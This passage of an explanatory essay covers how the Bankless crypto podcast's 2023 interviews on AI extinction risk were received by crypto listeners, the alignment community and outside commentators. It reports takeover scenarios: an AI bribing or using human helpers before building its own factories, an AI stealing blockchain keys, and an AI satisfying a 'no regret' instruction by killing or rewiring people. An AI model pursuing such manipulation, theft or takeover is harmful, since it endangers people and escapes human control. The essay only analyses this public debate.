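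People close to the show were working on this. On 7 May 2023, Soares and Turan both spoke at a Zuzalu workshop on crypto and AI alignment. The workshop's programme, *From Asimov's Laws to Ethereum's Protocol* (2023), includes the questions of whether AIs would use crypto to coordinate among themselves and whether the outcome would suit people. This is close to what Adams had dropped. One talk was a proposal to use cryptography to stop AIs from bribing humans. People would be unable to prove that they had done what the briber wanted, so an AI couldn't know whether its bribe had worked. Another speaker, Phil Daian, planned to argue that privacy and decentralization were the key to an aligned future.

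Buterin also spoke there. The outline of his talk lists both totalitarianism and "the human Moloch" among the ways the future could go badly, so he was considering too much control and too little coordination together. He would have been an obvious person to ask about the conflict in the show's AI interviews that spring, but he was not a guest on them.

The July episode with Soares and Turan has a few minutes on human coordination and six on "scalable coordination". Leahy's episode in June came closer to addressing the conflict. Bankless lists seven minutes on how AI regulation and crypto compare, followed by fifteen on human coordination. Hoffman therefore discussed regulation and crypto together, two months after the newsletter, with a guest who wanted the state to step in. If he ever argued for decentralization with someone who wanted central control of AI, it was most likely in this episode.

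### AI agents as customers

In April 2023, Hoffman warned readers that "The AI's are coming for our blockchains." Three years later, guests on the show welcomed the prospect. In *Haseeb Quereshi* (2026), a Bankless episode released on 2 March, a crypto investor argued that crypto was made for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, rather than for people. People hate checking long addresses and approving transactions they can't read. These are much smaller problems for an agent that has learned from text and code, and a smart contract does exactly what its code specifies. Bankless promoted another episode, about the launch of a blockchain called Tempo, with the claim that AI agents "are about to need native money".

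These claims came from guests and the show's advertising, so they don't prove that the hosts had stopped worrying. But they describe much the same technology that Adams had asked about, now with AIs as its customers. Crypto is convenient for a harmless agent because the agent can pay for computing time without a bank's permission, but a dangerous agent could pay the person mixing proteins the same way.

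A more hopeful possibility, based on Hanson's argument, is that agents with their own money would want to keep the system orderly for everyone. However, the property rights he had in mind depend on courts, and on neighbours who punish thieves because they fear being robbed next. A blockchain gives control of money to whoever has the secret key, even if they stole it. An AI that was good at stealing keys could take people's savings without breaking any rule the blockchain enforces.

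## How listeners responded

At the end of the follow-up session in February, Adams predicted that "the crypto community is going to dive down the rabbit hole" of AI. The hosts read Yudkowsky questions that some listeners had sent in. But crypto listeners left much less of a record than the AI alignment community, whose members transcribed the whole conversation and argued about it for weeks. A few commentators outside both groups also wrote about the show.

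### What crypto listeners asked

Yudkowsky had offered to come back if enough people in crypto wanted him to, so Adams asked listeners to send questions through Twitter and Discord. The *Full Transcript* includes the session that followed, in which the hosts asked listeners' questions along with their own.

A listener called Luke ethwalker thought he had found "a pretty huge hole" in the argument. He argued that an AI would need people to act for it in the physical world, and that even Yudkowsky's doomsday scenario relied on human helpers. Yudkowsky agreed that using people was probably the fastest way for an AI to begin. But he said people would be "glacially slow" by its standards, so it would have them help build microscopic factories and then do without them.

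The listener had picked a weak point in the scenario, because the AI has to go from using paid helpers to having its own factories before anyone stops it. A commenter under the transcript later criticized the same step. The commenter argued that the AI, however clever, would lack data from experiments nobody had run, and that people would probably notice the enormous factories and large sums of money needed to run them. Yudkowsky had told the hosts only that the AI need not advertise what it was doing.

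Another listener, stirs, asked why Yudkowsky was so sure that AI would kill everyone, and Adams asked why it wouldn't just leave Earth. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could gain a head start by using up Earth's energy first. He also thought that building an AI with slight concern for people was as hard as building one with full concern, just as a computer that runs Windows 11 only occasionally still needs somebody to write all of Windows 11.

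Hoffman relayed a more hopeful argument from the show's Discord, that AI might have to pick up human values because it learns from data people produce. Yudkowsky called this "a distant glimmer of hope". He thought an AI that predicts people well probably understands something about their values, and that researchers might be able to locate that understanding inside it. But he didn't expect to find morality as a single labelled part. An AI could also understand human values without acting on them, and nobody had an obvious way to make it plan according to those values.

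Before Hoffman raised that argument, Adams had passed on a complaint from people who dismissed the episode as "Doomerism". They said that every generation thinks it is the last and that neither nuclear weapons nor pandemics had ended the world. Yudkowsky answered with Laplace's rule, under which something that has happened *s* times in *n* opportunities has a (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of happening next time. For somebody who knows only that nuclear weapons were supposed to destroy the world and didn't, *s* = 0 and *n* = 1, so AI has a 1 in 3 chance of destroying the world. With nine more failed prophecies, the chance falls to 1 in 12.

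Yudkowsky argued that you learn nothing about AI by counting old prophecies, because the answer depends on which ones you include, and that the only way to do better is to study how the technology works. He could have added that nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so anyone who checks the record will find only failed ones, whether or not the next one is right.

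Hoffman repeated the listener's theory that Adams took the episode harder because he had children, then asked Yudkowsky whether it was futile to imagine humanity's future beyond about 30 years. Yudkowsky thought humanity was unlikely to have another 30 years, but said that predicting when something would happen was much harder than predicting whether it could be done at all.

### Views, sales and silence

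The YouTube page for the Yudkowsky interview (Bankless, 2023) had 294,537 views in a copy saved in September 2025. The video premiered on 20 February 2023, so those views may have accumulated over up to two and a half years. The count leaves out people who listened in podcast apps and includes viewers who came for Yudkowsky and never watched Bankless again. It gives a rough idea of the episode's reach, but doesn't show how many crypto listeners heard it or what they thought of it.

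Buying a collectible took more commitment than watching a video. Bankless's Christiano edition has 24 items, compared with 100 in the Yudkowsky edition. Ten percent of the Christiano edition's proceeds was for Bankless DAO rather than MIRI. Bankless DAO is a community organization connected with the show, and its members vote using tokens.

The drop from 100 to 24 is only weak evidence that interest in AI risk had faded by April. The 100 looks like a limit that Bankless set in advance, so more people may have wanted to buy. People also buy tokens because they like the artwork or hope to resell them at a profit, so even a sold-out edition would not show that the buyers feared AI.

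The Bankless website has even less evidence of how listeners reacted. The pages for its interviews with Hanson, Christiano and Leahy all show "No Responses" in the comment area, as does the newsletter in which Hoffman urged readers to spread the word about AI. The hosts had sent listeners to Twitter and Discord, which probably explains the lack of comments better than indifference does. One person who shared the Leahy interview on a small discussion site called it "pretty solid" and mentioned its ideas for regulation.

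In the note above Hoffman's newsletter, the Bankless team conceded that AI "may feel out-of-scope" for a publication about crypto and financial independence. Readers may have already complained that the show had left its subject, or the team may have wanted to answer that objection before anyone made it.

Listeners who comment are a poor guide to the rest of the audience. Suppose 100,000 people heard the interview and 10,000 of them were frightened by it. If 1 percent of the frightened listeners and 0.1 percent of the others post a comment, the frightened listeners write 100 comments and the others write 90. A tenth of the audience then writes more than half the comments. If sceptics are more likely to comment, the comments will instead understate how many listeners were frightened.

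The question session is also an imperfect record of listeners' views. The hosts chose which questions to read, and Adams blended the one from stirs with his own. Listeners Yudkowsky had convinced also had less reason to object. The questions show that some crypto listeners argued with him intelligently, but not how many agreed with him or forgot the episode within a week.

### The alignment community

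Andrea Miotti and a user called remember posted a transcript of the episode on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky founded. Another member, vonk, posted a transcript of the question session after spending more than eight hours fixing the transcription software's mistakes. Many errors remained in both transcripts. Some were harmless, such as "Elon Muck" and a "fish-and-chain" reaction where Yudkowsky had been talking about nuclear fission.

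Other errors attributed words to the wrong speaker. In one early version, Adams points out that countries have not destroyed the world with nuclear weapons, immediately admits that AI is harder, and asks why. It was Yudkowsky who said that AI was harder. A reader of the early version would have thought that Adams abandoned his objection without hearing an answer. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, published corrected versions in March 2023, and Miotti and remember later adopted his text.

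Yudkowsky suggested that people "in crypto who are good at breaking things" might try breaking AI systems, and Bensinger corrected "crypto" to "crypto[graphy]". A reader objected that on a cryptocurrency show the word could just as well mean cryptocurrency, which would make the remark an invitation to the Bankless audience. Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky had mentioned "cryptographical systems" moments later and often used the same comparison elsewhere. Bensinger was probably right, but some crypto listeners may well have thought Yudkowsky was talking to them.

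Most of the comments are about Yudkowsky rather than his interviewers. One exception came from a LessWrong user who became more convinced that Yudkowsky was wrong each time they heard him, but found the interviewers "pretty sane" and their objections "very reasonable". This user shared the hosts' doubts, so the compliment is weak evidence of how well the hosts conducted the interview. Adams was more critical, saying that he had sometimes asked too many questions at once and that Yudkowsky's bluntness had caught the hosts unprepared.

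Several commenters on the *Full Transcript* discussed whether the message could reach newcomers. One described "a communication failure between different cultures" and thought that many AI researchers outside the alignment field could be persuaded, but that Yudkowsky kept going off on tangents that displayed his knowledge without helping them follow him. Others suggested gentler introductions, and one replied that different people would need different explanations.

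In the same discussion, a reader looking for such an introduction believed that MIRI's staff put the chance of artificial general intelligence within 15 years above 90 percent. Bensinger said this sounded "wildly too confident". Some of his colleagues put it at 50 percent by about 2038, and he believed Yudkowsky's figure was higher. The reader traced the mistake partly to Yudkowsky's mentions of three, 15 and 16 years. In the interview, Yudkowsky had offered those numbers as possibilities straight after asking, "How the hell would I know?" Crypto listeners new to the subject could easily have mistaken them for a confident forecast too, since even a regular reader of LessWrong did.

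Another argument in the comments was about who counted as a serious critic. Yudkowsky had told the hosts that Christiano was the person who disagreed with him and held "a coherent technical view". A commenter objected that this left out François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, and had argued that a runaway intelligence explosion was impossible.

Yudkowsky joined the discussion to defend himself. He said he had already "easily struck down" Chollet's argument from the no-free-lunch theorems, under which, roughly, no learning method is best at every possible problem, so it would be dishonest to present Chollet as his leading opponent. The commenter accepted that Chollet had not proved his strong claim, but thought that Yudkowsky's arguments did not justify his confidence either. Others in the thread asked why Yudkowsky had not mentioned Eric Drexler,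 an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, who had proposed building AI as many separate services.

Yudkowsky's suggestion of Hanson and Christiano mattered because the Bankless hosts knew too little about AI to judge which critics were worth hearing. Neither was a sympathetic choice, but Yudkowsky still had a large say in who assessed his argument.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5 percent, went through the episode segment by segment in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), responding to Yudkowsky rather than the hosts. Pope argued that we can learn almost nothing about training AI from evolution, because evolution could shape only how people learn and what they find rewarding, whereas training adjusts an AI's thinking directly. He also argued that learning from human text would make AIs more like people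 than Yudkowsky expected. Hoffman had brought a similar argument from the Discord, so at least one idea from the crypto audience had a specialist's support.

On the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Bensinger's corrected transcript drew two comments. One commenter urged everyone to listen but warned them to expect to be "existentially troubled for days afterwards", much as Adams had warned his own audience. The other had searched the web for "diamondoid bacteria", the tiny machines in Yudkowsky's scenario, and found the phrase used only by Yudkowsky and people quoting him.

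The Christiano episode attracted less discussion on LessWrong. The post *Interview with Paul Christiano* consists of a link and timestamps, and it has no comments. Readers there could already find his views in his own writing, so the lack of comments is weak evidence that they cared less about the calmer guest.

### Commentators outside both groups

On 17 April 2023, the day the Hanson interview reached the public feed, a blogger reviewed it in *A strange and interesting podcast on AI, AI Doom, and the future*. The blogger had seen only one other Bankless episode, the February interview with Yudkowsky. The post describes the hosts as people who know about crypto but not AI, "so they got blindsided" in that interview.

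That is mostly fair, and close to Adams's own account. But Adams had some background before the interview. He told Yudkowsky that he had read a lot of his writing and had heard him on Sam Harris's podcast in 2018. He was surprised by how little hope Yudkowsky had left.

In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, the political commentator Richard Hanania wrote that he, like many people, was "taken aback" by the Bankless interview. He then discovered that Hanson had been arguing with Yudkowsky for years. He said his rule of trusting "smart-seeming arrogant doomers" conflicted with his rule of trusting Hanson. He invited both men onto his own podcast, but only Hanson came.

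Hanania reacted much as Adams did, and he too asked questions he thought some people would call dumb, including why programmers couldn't just tell an AI not to make people regret creating it. He quickly saw that an AI could obey by killing everyone, and Hanson added that it could also rearrange people's brains so they never regretted anything. Hanson put the chance of a sudden AI takeoff ending the world below 1 percent. Hanania came away "much more optimistic about the possibility of my children reaching adulthood", though Hanson expected artificial life to conquer the Earth eventually.

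Hanania's relief is evidence that Hanson could reassure a worried parent, but Hanania already trusted Hanson and said he would keep looking for pessimists who might change his mind. During the conversation, Hanania mentioned that Yudkowsky's Bankless interview had got a lot of attention online, but said he had forgotten the podcast's name.
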